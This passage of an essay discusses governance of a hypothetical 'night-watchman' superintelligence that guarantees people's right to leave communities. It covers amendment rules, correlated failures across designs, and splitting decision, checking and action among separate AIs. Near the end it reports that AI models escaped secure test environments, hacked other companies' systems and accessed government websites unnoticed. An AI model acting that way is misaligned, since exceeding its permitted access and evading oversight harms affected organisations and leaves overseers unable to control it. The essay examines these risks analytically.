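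The critic of AI 2040's epilogue suggested that forcing children to share one's aims could violate the scenario's universal rights. That seems right if parents have a child's brain rewritten. It is much less clear if a school teaches one faith and never mentions another, and most of the children a right of exit is meant to help attend such schools.

### Who writes the guarantor's rules

Forethought would let watchmen accept changes from legitimate authorities, such as a new prohibition that everyone has voted for, but it leaves open who would vote and how. It warns that a code that is too broad and hard to change could stop moral progress, while one that is too narrow or too easy to change would let dangerous people evade or rewrite it. Avi Parrack, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, says he long opposed strong government in space because he feared tyranny. He now thinks people might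 set definitions of "catastrophe" and "tyranny" that later generations can amend.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes that the world's major powers must agree before anyone can amend the AI's duties or retire it. The rules should not name particular countries, since those countries may no longer matter in a century. A panel could settle unclear cases as courts do, or the AI could work out what bargain the powers would reach if each had influence in proportion to its strength.

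This makes sense for preventing war, because the major powers are the ones who could fight one. It is a poor way to define a right of exit, since the people who need that right have little bargaining power. Voting does not help them much either. Suppose a tenth of each community's members may one day need to leave. If only the communities' leaders vote, these members have no say, and if everyone votes, they can lose by nine to one.

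A designer therefore has reason to protect the right to leave from ordinary amendment and let people vote on details such as notice periods and payments. Whoever writes the protected part will probably get something wrong, perhaps the age at which a child may use the right. The mistake would also last longer in a distant settlement. A correction from Earth would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that past empires held together when messages took up to about three months, and in three months light travels less than a tenth of the way to the nearest star.

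### When the guarantor fails

Hannah can leave one community for another, but she cannot leave the superintelligence that guarantees her right to do so. If it is the strongest power in every settlement and someone captures it, or it has a serious fault, the guarantee can fail in all of them at once.

Forethought worries that identical watchmen would all share the same bug. Using different designs would avoid this but raise the chance that at least one is faulty. If each design independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing, relying on a single design leaves a 1 per cent chance that every settlement loses its protection. With ten designs, the chance that all fail is practically zero, but the chance that at least one fails is 9.6 per cent.

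Whether one design or several is safer depends on the danger. Physicists do not know whether anyone could trigger *vacuum decay*, a process that would destroy all matter in a bubble growing at the speed of light. If someone can, a fault in one of the systems guarding against it might be enough to destroy everything within reach, so a single, very well-tested design may be safer. When a guarantor of exit fails, the people it was supposed to protect suffer, but nearby guarantors can still notice and help. This is a reason to use several designs for guaranteeing exit, and perhaps to keep that job separate from preventing cosmic disasters. Several designs help less if they all come from similar training methods, because their faults will then tend to coincide.

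The night-watchman proposal would also divide power within one place. One AI would decide what to do, another would check that the decision was within the rules, and a third would act. For Hannah, the second could confirm that she really wants to leave before the third opened the gate. If all three served the same company, the separation would not protect her much. A participant in the discussion of *On owning galaxies* thought there was a strong possibility that future AIs would follow their developer's specification, as current ones are supposed to. Hannah's right to leave would then depend on what the developer had written. The same participant expected that "nobody gets anything" if the AIs did not follow any human purpose.

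Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that watchmen would enforce only their narrow code. Current systems are far from offering such guarantees. Alexander wrote in July 2026 that alignment techniques for today's AIs "mostly-sort-of-work". In October, *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Finn, 2026) described recent revelations that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had escaped secure test environments and hacked into other companies' systems. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also accessed websites of two US government bodies, and that the company did not notice at the time.

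AI 2040 does not propose giving sovereignty to systems like these. In the scenario, AIs at the level of top human experts work on alignment for years inside guarded data centres before governments trust any AI with final control of weapons. Alexander says superintelligence arrives soon afterwards mainly for the sake of the story. He would let the AIs take until 2100 if they said they needed that long to be sure.
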